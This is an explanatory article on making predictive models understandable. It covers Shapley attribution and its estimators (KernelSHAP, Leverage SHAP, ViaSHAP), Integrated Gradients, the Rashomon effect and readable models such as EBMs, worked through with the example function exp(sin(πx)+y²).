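# Explaining the predictions of deep models with Shapley attribution, symbolic regression and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

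## Why a deep network is harder to read than a regression

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to data, that turns inputs into an output, such as a patient's age and weight into an estimate of blood pressure, or the pixels of a photograph into the name of an object. Explaining the model means describing how its outputs depend on its inputs. In older statistical models, the fitted rule is usually short enough that people can see this dependence by reading it. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, joined by thousands or billions of adjustable weights, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading the weights. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to make models understandable. Shapley attribution divides one prediction among its inputs. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data or the model's outputs. A Kolmogorov-Arnold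 network (KAN) is a network built from one-variable curves, which an analyst can plot and sometimes identify as known functions.

### What an analyst reads off a regression

Suppose someone fits a linear regression to the records of a few hundred adults and gets this equation for systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (the numbers are invented):

pressure = 88 + 0.5 × age + 0.8 × BMI

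Both coefficients are positive, so the prediction rises with age and with body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height. Each additional year of age raises the predicted pressure by half a unit, whatever the person's BMI. The standard error of a coefficient measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of the population to the next, and is 0.05 for age and 0.3 for BMI. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.4 to 0.6 for age and 0.2 to 1.4 for BMI, so the data give a precise estimate of the age effect but only a rough one of the BMI effect.

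A single prediction is just as easy to explain. The equation gives 142 for a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30, and 134.6 for a 50-year-old with a BMI of 27, who serves as the reference, or the case to compare with. Of the difference of 7.4, the ten extra years account for 5 and the three extra points of BMI for 2.4. These two numbers form an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input, that divides a prediction among the inputs. The division is unambiguous here because neither contribution depends on the other input.

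Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the same kind of sum to predict the logarithm of the odds. A coefficient of 0.7 means that one more unit of the input multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. The effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.67, but raises one of 0.01 only to about 0.02.

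Like a linear regression, an additive model sums one term per input, but each term can be a curve instead of a straight line. The prediction is a constant plus the height of every curve at the person's values. Curves can be a large improvement over straight lines. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of criminal reoffending, where risk should fall with age and then level off, which no single coefficient on age can express. A widely used additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its predictions as a sum of contributions from the inputs, easy to plot and exact for each case. An EBM may also include a few terms for pairs of inputs.

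Regression coefficients can also mislead. If the equation above includes waist circumference as well as BMI, few people in the sample will have a high value of one and a low value of the other, so it is hard to estimate their separate effects. When two inputs are correlated at r = 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²), or about 3.2, times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. If two standardised inputs a and b are nearly equal, 3a + b and a + 3b give nearly the same predictions but rank the inputs in opposite order.

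The other trouble is a wrong form. Leo Breiman, the statistician who devised random forests, complained in 2001 of hundreds of articles that claimed proof of something because a coefficient was significant at the 5 per cent level, with little thought for whether a linear model could have produced the data at all. A small function shows how bad this can get:

f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²)

This example comes from *KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, and *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reused it as a first benchmark. It is useful because the correct answer is known, so an analyst can try attribution, symbolic regression and a KAN and check each method's result against it.

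A linear regression fitted to a very large sample of f, with x and y drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, gives y a coefficient of zero because f takes the same value at y and −y. Yet moving y from 0 to 1 multiplies the output by 2.72. The coefficient on x is about 1.56, which implies that the output is about 3.1 higher at x = 1 than at x = −1, when the true values are equal. More data would shrink the standard errors but would not correct either misleading coefficient. The linear fit accounts for about 41 per cent of the variance of f, and the best additive model, with one free curve for x and one for y, accounts for about 92 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent comes from the interaction between x and y.

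### What goes missing in a deep network

That remainder is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With y at 0, moving x from 0 to 0.5 raises f from 1 to 2.72, a gain of 1.72. With y at 1, the same move raises f from 2.72 to 7.39, a gain of 4.67. Between the points (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), f rises by 6.39. Changing x alone produces 1.72 of this, changing y alone produces another 1.72, and the other 2.95 appears only when both change. Dividing that 2.95 between x and y requires a rule, and Shapley attribution is one such rule.

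A regression can contain interactions too, but only those that the analyst has put there, and each has a coefficient of its own. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and a network is free to use any of them without listing which. (In this case there is a way out. The logarithm of f is sin(πx) + y², which is perfectly additive, so an analyst who knew to take logarithms could draw the whole function as two curves. Usually nobody knows the right transformation beforehand.)

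Nor do the weights fill the place of the coefficients. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where unit j forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ, applies a fixed bent function σ and passes the result on with weight aⱼ. A common σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A deep network feeds the outputs of one such layer into the next. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue changes to the weights that leave every output exactly as it was. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights is one. Another, for ReLU units, is to double a unit's incoming weights and its constant and halve its outgoing weights, so the size of a single weight means nothing by itself. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points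 out, the swapping works for any σ while the rescaling fails for common alternatives such as tanh. Tanh units allow a change of sign instead. A layer of d units has d! orderings, which for ten units is already 3,628,800 sets of weights for one function.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that relabelling and rescaling units is more than cosmetic, at least in networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues measured how similar a network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs, which is a standard way to infer what a network is computing. Their test case was XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. When the networks had more units than the task needs, two of them could compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated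 patterns of internal similarity, and two networks computing different functions could have highly correlated patterns. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under stated conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights makes the pattern unique again. But an analyst who does not know that training chose that version cannot reliably infer the computation from the internal responses.

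A method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs avoids this difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the term implementation invariance for the requirement that models computing the same function get the same attributions. Shapley values calculated from a model's outputs meet this requirement. But the curves inside a KAN can differ between models that produce the same output.

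Even a complete account of one network doesn't show what another, equally accurate one would do. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) formally defines the Rashomon set as every model whose loss (its measured error) is within a chosen tolerance of the best loss observed. Unlike the relabelled networks above, these models compute different functions, and they can yield different explanations of the same prediction. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek (2023) built a synthetic dataset on which four models perform practically identically but describe different relationships between the variables. Linear models can also differ in this way, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) uses pairs of them that make similar predictions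 but weight the inputs differently.

Averaging several good models, as Breiman suggested, only partly helps. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) reports that when the models differ widely on stress tests, their average can do worse on those tests than the best single model. Anyone drawing a conclusion about the data from an explanation therefore needs to check whether it still holds with a different model.

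### Accounts of the model and accounts of the world

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, make the usual distinction between post-hoc and built-in explanations. A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's predictions after training, without changing the model, and may be only approximate. A built-in explanation is the model itself, when the model is simple enough to read, so it is exact. Either kind can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. The split of 7.4 into 5 and 2.4 was local, and the equation it came from was global.

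A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the predictions of the model being explained, rather than the outcomes recorded in the data. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It does not measure whether the model is right about the world, so a faithful explanation of a bad model will reproduce its errors. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure the two separately by rebuilding predictions from an explanation and scoring them on unseen data, once against the model's output and once against the real outcome.

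A surrogate with high fidelity in this sense may still use different inputs from the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in its inputs, so a linear surrogate can use race to approximate nonlinear effects that it cannot represent. Its coefficients can then be misleading, as in any regression with correlated inputs. Rudin concludes that COMPAS may not depend on race at all beyond those correlations.

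By these definitions, a KAN is meant to be a readable model. If it is trained on data, its curves are a built-in explanation of the KAN, but they don't explain any other network. It is a post-hoc explanation only when it is trained to reproduce another model's outputs. Symbolic regression can also be built-in or post-hoc, while Shapley attribution always needs an existing model to explain.

Much confusion comes from asking one method to answer another's question. People who ask for an explanation may want any of the following.

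| Question | Where to look | The case of f(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drove this prediction? | Shapley attribution | How to divide the rise of 6.39 from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) |
| What function does the model compute? | Symbolic regression or a KAN, fitted to the model's outputs | Recovering exp(sin(πx) + y²) from examples of its output |
| What would change the outcome? | A counterfactual search, which looks for a small change of input that alters the result | At (0.5, 1), lowering y to 0.78 brings the output from 7.39 to 5 |
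| What holds in the world? | Experiments and causal analysis, perhaps starting from a formula fitted to data | Whether changing the real quantity behind y would change the real outcome |

Rudin's example of a counterfactual is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. An attribution does not provide this information about the lender's model, because debt may contribute most to the refusal even if no feasible reduction in debt would reverse it. Neither the counterfactual nor the attribution establishes whether having less debt causes people to repay more reliably. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that most attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference and are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

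### Whether to explain a black box or fit a readable model

Rudin (2018) objects to post-hoc explanation where the stakes are high, arguing that it cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that was could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are. For tables of data with meaningful columns, accepting this risk usually brings no gain in accuracy, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while reading the models led to corrections in the data that improved accuracy much more. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules using age, sex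 and the number of past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

The 2025 paper adds a theoretical argument that uses the Rashomon effect to support Rudin's position. When outcomes are noisy, many models are about equally good. If the set of good models is large, and simple models can approximate complicated ones reasonably well, then some of the good models are likely to be simple. The argument does not extend to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where Rudin grants that very complex networks dominate. It also does not guarantee that a given dataset has a good simple model, so the size of the gap between simple and complex models has to be measured in each case.

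On tabular data, that gap has recently grown. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets that represent real prediction tasks from a pool of 1,053, and set up a continuing public comparison on them. It rates methods by Elo, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91 per cent of comparisons, and an untuned random forest is set at 1,000. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so lower values are better. The rows below come from the full ranking of 99 entries that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published at the end of October.

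| Method | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted decision trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM | additive curves | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | coefficients | 988 | 33.8% |

The last three entries are tuned and averaged over several settings, while Kumo-Tabular runs with its defaults. The EBM is only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, for years the standard black box for tables. LightGBM should beat it on about 71 per cent of datasets, but its average error in the table is only about 4 per cent lower. The pretrained networks at the top lead by more. They learn from many other tables, often synthetic, and then predict on a new one without retraining. Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it would beat the EBM on about 98 per cent of datasets. Rudin's 2025 statement that complex neural networks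 "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" no longer holds for tabular data in general.

A readable model can be nearly as accurate as a deep network on a particular problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 442,067 responses to an American health survey. The task was to identify people who had had a heart attack, and the score was the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case. Removing two inputs that are consequences of heart disease rather than warnings of it, such as an earlier diagnosis of angina, lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The ten scores then lay within 0.0045 of each other, so removing those inputs made about ten times as much difference as the choice of model. The explainable boosting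 machine (EBM) scored 0.8430, logistic regression 0.8405 and the best pretrained network 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for the 88,413 people in the test group, while that network took 19 minutes.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model also depends on which model the analyst chooses. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored close to boosted trees on one dataset (0.782 against 0.815, where 1 is perfect) but far below them on another (0.476 against 0.942). A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that second dataset, so most of the loss came from logistic regression being linear. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets and found that EBMs and symbolic regression did best when the target was a number. For yes-or-no targets, the methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which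 method would do best.

Average results over 51 datasets can't settle whether a readable model will match a black box on a new dataset, but checking takes little effort. Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurately readable models do the same job, and an analyst can do the same without waiting for a law. If an EBM or a short formula is so close in accuracy that nobody would notice the difference in use, the case for a black box with a post-hoc explanation is weak. The case is much stronger when the gap is wide enough to matter, or when the inputs are images or text, which have no meaningful columns to draw curves for. An auditor has to explain the existing model, because it is already in use for decisions about people and a more readable replacement would not show how those decisions were made.

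## Computing Shapley attributions

Shapley attribution takes its rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together could share what they earn. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average of what they add to a group. To explain a prediction, the method treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the prediction and the model's output at the reference as the amount to share.

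### The game and the formula

A set of inputs whose values are known is a coalition. The value function v(S) specifies the model's output when only the inputs in coalition S are known. The simplest version sets those inputs to their actual values and leaves the others at the reference, while other versions average over values from the data. For f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) at the point (0.5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, there are four coalitions:

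| Known inputs | Point evaluated | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 1 |
| x | (0.5, 0) | e ≈ 2.72 |
| y | (0, 1) | e ≈ 2.72 |
| x and y | (0.5, 1) | e² ≈ 7.39 |

The contribution of x is 1.72 when it comes before y and 4.67 when it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average over these two possible orders, (e² − 1)/2, or about 3.19. The same calculation gives 3.19 for y, and together they account for the whole rise of 6.39.

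With d inputs there are d! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison, because only the set of inputs already known matters. Collecting the repeats gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions of that size. The formula averages the contribution of i over the coalitions of each size and then averages the results over all sizes.

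Four axioms single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same attribution.
- Null player: an input that never changes the output receives zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The axioms leave only one rule because they determine how to divide each part of the value function. Any value function is a sum of amounts that each appear only when all the members of some group are present. In the running example, these are the 1.72 from x alone, the 1.72 from y alone and the interaction of 2.95. For each amount, inputs outside the group are null players and receive nothing, inputs inside it are interchangeable and receive equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the amount.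 Linearity allows these shares to be added across groups, so each input receives its own amount, half of every pair's amount, a third of every trio's amount, and so on. For x this is 1.72 + 2.95/2, again 3.19. The equal division of interactions therefore comes from the axioms, not from the model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularised Shapley values for explaining models under the name SHAP. Their version of the uniqueness result replaces linearity with consistency, which requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Symmetry is still needed, although they maintained that consistency makes it redundant. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A simple example is the rule that always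 reveals x first, which gives 1.72 to x and 4.67 to y. This rule satisfies efficiency and consistency and gives null players nothing, but it violates symmetry because it favours whichever input comes last.

### Choosing the output scale

The same prediction has different attributions on different scales. On the logarithmic scale, the four outputs in the table become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The inputs do not interact on this scale, so x and y each receive exactly 1. This means that each input multiplies the output by e, whatever the value of the other input. The contribution of 3.19 on the original scale is an average of two different effects.

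Shapley attributions for a classifier usually explain either the probability or the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). Suppose a model starts from a probability of 0.5, input A adds 5 to the log-odds and input B adds 3. A and B then receive 5 and 3 on the log-odds scale, but 0.27 and 0.23 on the probability scale. The probability attributions are nearly equal, despite A's much stronger effect on the log-odds, because either input alone raises the probability above 0.95 and leaves little for the other to add.

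With three or more inputs, a change of scale can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the output is 2 with only A known and 1 with only B known, but 10 with A and C known and 12 with B and C known. Then B has a larger Shapley value than A on the original scale and a smaller one on the logarithmic scale, whatever the outputs for the other coalitions. An analyst cannot convert attributions from one scale to the other and has to recompute them.

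The probability scale suits a reader who wants to know how a risk of 30 per cent came about, or who acts on a probability threshold. Log-odds are better for comparing the effect of an input across people with very different risks. Sarpong and Commey treat the score before it is converted to a probability as the standard output to explain in classification. A reader who does not know which scale the analyst chose can make little sense of the attributions.

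### Permutation sampling

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every coalition of inputs, and d inputs form 2^d coalitions. Ten inputs require 1,024 evaluations and thirty require more than a billion, which would take 12 days for a single prediction at a thousandth of a second each. If the value function averages over 100 rows of data instead of using one reference point, each coalition requires 100 runs of the model.

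Permutation sampling estimates the average from a random selection of orders. The analyst draws an order, starts at the reference and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, running the model after each switch. The change in output after each switch is one observation of that input's contribution. An input's estimated Shapley value is the average of its observations over many orders. The estimate has no systematic error. The changes in each order add up to the full difference in output, so the attributions satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders the analyst draws.

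The sampled estimates converge slowly. In the running example, x contributes 1.72 in half of the orders and 4.67 in the other half, so its contribution in a single random order has a standard deviation of 1.48. The standard error after M random orders is 1.48/√M. Reducing it to 1 per cent of the attribution takes about 2,100 orders, even though the function has only four coalitions.

A simple remedy is to follow each order with its reverse. Averaging over one such pair gives x its exact attribution, 3.19, but only because the function has no interaction among three inputs. If a third factor also multiplied the output by e, each input's correct attribution would be 6.36. A pair of orders would then give x 7.21 when x comes first or last and 4.67 when it comes in the middle.

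### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each model output for at most two inputs, the one just switched on and the one about to be. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, uses each output to estimate all the attributions at once. It does so by fitting a regression:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions, excluding the empty and the full one, with probabilities proportional to a weight π(S).
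2. Run the model to obtain v(S) for each of them.
3. Fit the additive model v(S) ≈ φ₀ + (the sum of φᵢ over the inputs in S) by least squares, under the constraints that φ₀ equals v(∅), the output at the reference, and that the other coefficients add up to the prediction minus v(∅).
4. Take the coefficients φᵢ as the attributions.

The weight, or kernel, is

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|))

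With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times the 0.0014 for a coalition of five. Small and large coalitions show most directly the effect of one input alone or the effect of removing it. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, and the two constraints come from these infinite weights, which mean that the regression must fit both points exactly.

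When the sample contains every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the running example, the regression has two points to fit, one for x alone and one for y alone, and the function rises by 1.72 at each. The coefficients must add up to 6.39, so the best fit is 3.19 for each, which misses both points by 1.48, half of the interaction. The additive model therefore describes the function poorly even though its coefficients are the correct Shapley values. On the logarithmic scale, the additive model fits perfectly, so KernelSHAP returns the exact answer once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients.

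The kernel distinguishes KernelSHAP from LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear surrogate around one prediction. LIME uses weights chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that such weights do not generally produce Shapley values.

Regression on a sample of coalitions could in principle give biased estimates. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data on income. Nearly all the error in both versions was random variation between runs, which was much smaller for the original, so they recommended the original. They also proposed paired sampling, in which every coalition is sampled together with its complement, the set of all the other inputs.

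### Methods that use the model's internals

The estimators above treat the model as a black box, but using its structure can eliminate most of the computation. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The earlier division of 7.4 mmHg between age and BMI used the same calculation, with the reference person's values in place of the averages.

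TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and for sums of trees, such as boosted trees and random forests. A tree's prediction depends on which leaf the case reaches, and only the inputs tested on the path to a leaf can affect whether a case reaches it. All other inputs are null players for that leaf. In a tree of depth four, each leaf therefore involves at most 16 coalitions, even if the table has a hundred columns. Because Shapley values are linear, the algorithm can add up the results over leaves and trees. It also has further shortcuts for deep trees.

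DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at the reference and computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do, so one backward pass yields an attribution for every input. DeepSHAP defines the multipliers by the Shapley values of the network's small components. If the components of f are its sine, its square, the sum and the exponential, then at (0.5, 0.5) the exponent rises from 0 to 1.25 and the output from 1 to 3.49, so the exponential's multiplier is 1.99. Since x adds 1 to the exponent and y adds 0.25, they receive 1.99 and 0.50. The exact Shapley values are 1.96 and 0.53. The difference comes from treating the exponential as a straight line. It is small here, but a deep network has many such components.

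Integrated Gradients divides the prediction by a different rule. It moves all the inputs together along a straight line from the reference r to the actual point and adds up each input's effect on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

In practice, the analyst averages the gradient over a few dozen points on the line. The attributions add up to the full difference, as Shapley values do, but the individual values can be quite different. Between (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 2.26 to x and 4.13 to y, while the Shapley values are 3.19 each. Along the line, sin(πx) rises mostly early, when the output is still low, and y² rises mostly late, when the same increase in the exponent raises the output more. On the logarithmic scale, both methods give 1 to each input. They therefore differ only on the interaction, which Integrated Gradients divides according to the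 path and the Shapley formula divides equally.

### What recent estimators improve

KernelSHAP's kernel is well justified as a regression weight, but using it as the sampling probability too was a heuristic. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaced that probability with one derived from leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can affect a regression. For this regression, the leverage score of a coalition S is 1/C(d, |S|). The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, picks a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. It still fits the regression with the original weights, correcting for the new sampling probabilities.

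Musco and Witter proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to d log d is enough for a fit close to the best possible one. The error in the attributions also depends on how badly an additive model fits the game, so strong interactions require a larger sample. In their experiments, they measured the squared error of the attributions divided by the squared size of the true ones. The averages below are for ten evaluations per input.

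| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities (crime) | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Unlike the basic version, the library's version samples coalitions in pairs and avoids repeats. On three of the four datasets, these two changes reduced the error by a larger factor than the new probabilities did. Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP's error is on average about 50 per cent lower than that of the library's version. Because this is a squared error, the typical deviation falls by only about 30 per cent. On the crime data, it falls from 15 to 12 per cent of the size of the attributions.

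Regression adjustment replaces the additive model with a better one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits boosted trees to the sampled values of v(S). It computes the trees' exact Shapley values, which is fast, and adds an estimate of the Shapley values of the trees' errors. Shapley values are linear, so the sum estimates the Shapley values of v. The trees overfit their training sample, which makes their errors look smaller than they are. To remove this bias, the method splits the sample into ten parts and corrects each fit using only the part left out of its training.

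With 40 evaluations per input, the tree-based method's average squared error over eight datasets was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP. After taking square roots, the typical error was about 1.2 per cent of the size of the attributions for the tree-based method, 2.1 per cent for Leverage SHAP, 3.0 per cent for KernelSHAP and 3.8 per cent for permutation sampling. Any of these methods is accurate enough for a bar chart of the main inputs. The tree-based method is worse than KernelSHAP when the sample is very small, and it had an advantage on the larger datasets, where the model being explained was itself a random forest.

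In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. Each input's attribution is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every interaction it belongs to. Their most useful result is a proof that, with paired sampling, ordinary KernelSHAP gives exactly the same attributions as a regression that includes every interaction between two inputs, provided the sample is large enough to fit that regression.

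The running example suggests why. Under the constraints, a pair of complementary coalitions affects the fit only through the difference between their two outputs. Let zᵢ be 1 if input i is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. The interaction of inputs i and j is present in a coalition when zᵢzⱼ = 1, and in its complement when (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ) = 1. The difference is zᵢ + zⱼ − 1, which contains no products, so an additive model can fit it perfectly. For an interaction of three inputs, the same subtraction gives an expression that still contains products.

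Pairing therefore handles two-way interactions without extra computation, and PolySHAP improves on it only by including three-way terms. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 games from tables, images and text. They found clear gains on several tables with 8 to 30 inputs, but modest gains with 60 or more inputs. A table with 101 columns has 166,650 three-way terms, far more than the 20,000 evaluations allowed in the tests.

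Pairing is less reliable in estimators that average over coalitions without fitting a regression. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) proved that pairing reduces the error of such an average when the outputs for a coalition and its complement tend to have the same sign, and showed that it can increase the error otherwise. Their method, Adalina, subtracts a running mean of the outputs from every observation. A constant has no effect on Shapley values, but removing it makes the observations smaller and the average less variable. Adalina needs memory proportional to d, while a regression needs memory proportional to d². If the outputs stay within fixed limits, the number of evaluations needed for a given absolute error also grows in proportion to d. Li and colleagues tested Adalina with up to 3,072 inputs. It did well for several related attribution rules, but they found that the unbiased version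 of KernelSHAP can be significantly better for the Shapley value itself. Adalina's main appeal is for problems with too many players for a regression to be practical.

### Learning the attributions during training

All these estimators start from scratch for every prediction. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViaSHAP, which avoids this by making the attributions part of the model. The network outputs one attribution per input feature, and the prediction is their sum.

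Such a sum could divide the prediction among the inputs in any way, so training has to push the numbers towards Shapley values. For each training case, the procedure draws random coalitions using KernelSHAP's kernel and reruns the network with the inputs outside the coalition set to their reference values. It compares the change in output from the reference with the sum of the numbers that the network assigned to the coalition's inputs. The training loss includes the square of this difference as well as the prediction error. Alkhatib and colleagues proved that a network which minimises the squared differences outputs its own exact Shapley values. In practice, training also has to minimise prediction error and may not reach the minimum, so the accuracy of the numbers needs checking.

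They checked it on 25 tabular datasets by running the unbiased KernelSHAP on the finished networks until it converged. The networks' attributions were generally very similar to KernelSHAP's, and closer to them than those of FastSHAP, a separate network trained to predict the Shapley values of an existing model. Giving the squared differences more weight in training made the attributions more accurate without harming the predictions, up to about 200 times the default weight. The attributions were also significantly more accurate when the sum did not pass through a final function that turns it into a probability, which is another reason to explain a classifier's score.

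The version of ViaSHAP built as a Kolmogorov-Arnold network had the best average rank for predictive accuracy, although its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. Versions built as ordinary networks predicted significantly worse. All the methods ran with default settings, so the comparison does not show how they would perform after careful tuning. ViaSHAP is an option for someone who can choose the model and needs attributions quickly for every case. It cannot explain a model that is already in use, and the calculation behind its attributions is as hard to interpret as any other network.

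### Choosing a sample size and reporting the error

With few inputs, it is practical to evaluate every coalition, which eliminates sampling error. Twelve inputs have 4,096 coalitions and fifteen have 32,768. TreeSHAP also avoids sampling error for tree models of any size. Otherwise, a reasonable start is KernelSHAP or Leverage SHAP with paired sampling and about 40 evaluations per input, a level at which Witter and colleagues measured errors of 2 to 3 per cent. Those percentages describe the attributions as a whole, so a small attribution can be wrong by a much larger fraction of its own size.

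The simplest way to estimate the error for a particular case is to repeat the whole calculation, say ten times with different random numbers, and take the standard deviation of each attribution over the runs. If the value function averages over a random selection of data rows, each run should draw new rows too, because they are a second source of error. Covert and Lee showed how to estimate the uncertainty from a single run. Attributions that add up to the prediction can still be imprecise, because permutation sampling and KernelSHAP force them to add up from the start.

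The variance falls in proportion to the number of evaluations, so a trial run also predicts the sample size needed:

evaluations needed = evaluations in the trial × (standard error in the trial / target standard error)²

Suppose a trial with 1,000 evaluations gives two inputs attributions of 0.30 and 0.26, and the difference has a standard error of 0.03. A gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 evaluations, and the gap, if it stayed the same, would then be nearly three standard errors wide. The analyst should calculate the standard error of the difference directly from the repeated runs, because the errors of the attributions sum to zero and so are not independent. If the aim is only to identify the few most important inputs, sampling can stop once the confidence intervals separate them from the rest. *SHAP@k* (2023) deals with this problem.

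Uncertainty estimates need a correction when coalitions are sampled without replacement and the sample covers a large share of them. An ordinary bootstrap treats the observed coalitions as draws from an infinite population, so it would still give a nonzero error after the analyst had evaluated every coalition and no sampling error remained. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, adapts methods from survey sampling, where the same problem arises when a poll reaches most of a small population. The corrected variance is roughly the ordinary variance multiplied by the fraction of coalitions left out. With 3,000 of 4,096 coalitions sampled, it is about a quarter of the ordinary variance.

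The reported result should include enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation. For the running example, it could read, "x contributes 3.2 to the prediction at (0.5, 1) relative to the baseline (0, 0), measured on the original output scale, with a standard error of 0.1 from 200 random orders without pairing."

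## Deciding what it means for an input to be absent

A neural network needs a number for every input, so to calculate the value function, an analyst has to replace the absent inputs with something. The calculations so far used the values of one reference point. Other replacements are also common, and the choice can change an attribution far more than the sampling errors of a few per cent discussed above.

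### Three value functions

Let x be the case to explain, S the set of known inputs and R the set of remaining ones. The usual choices are:

- Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_R). The inputs in R take their values from a fixed reference r.
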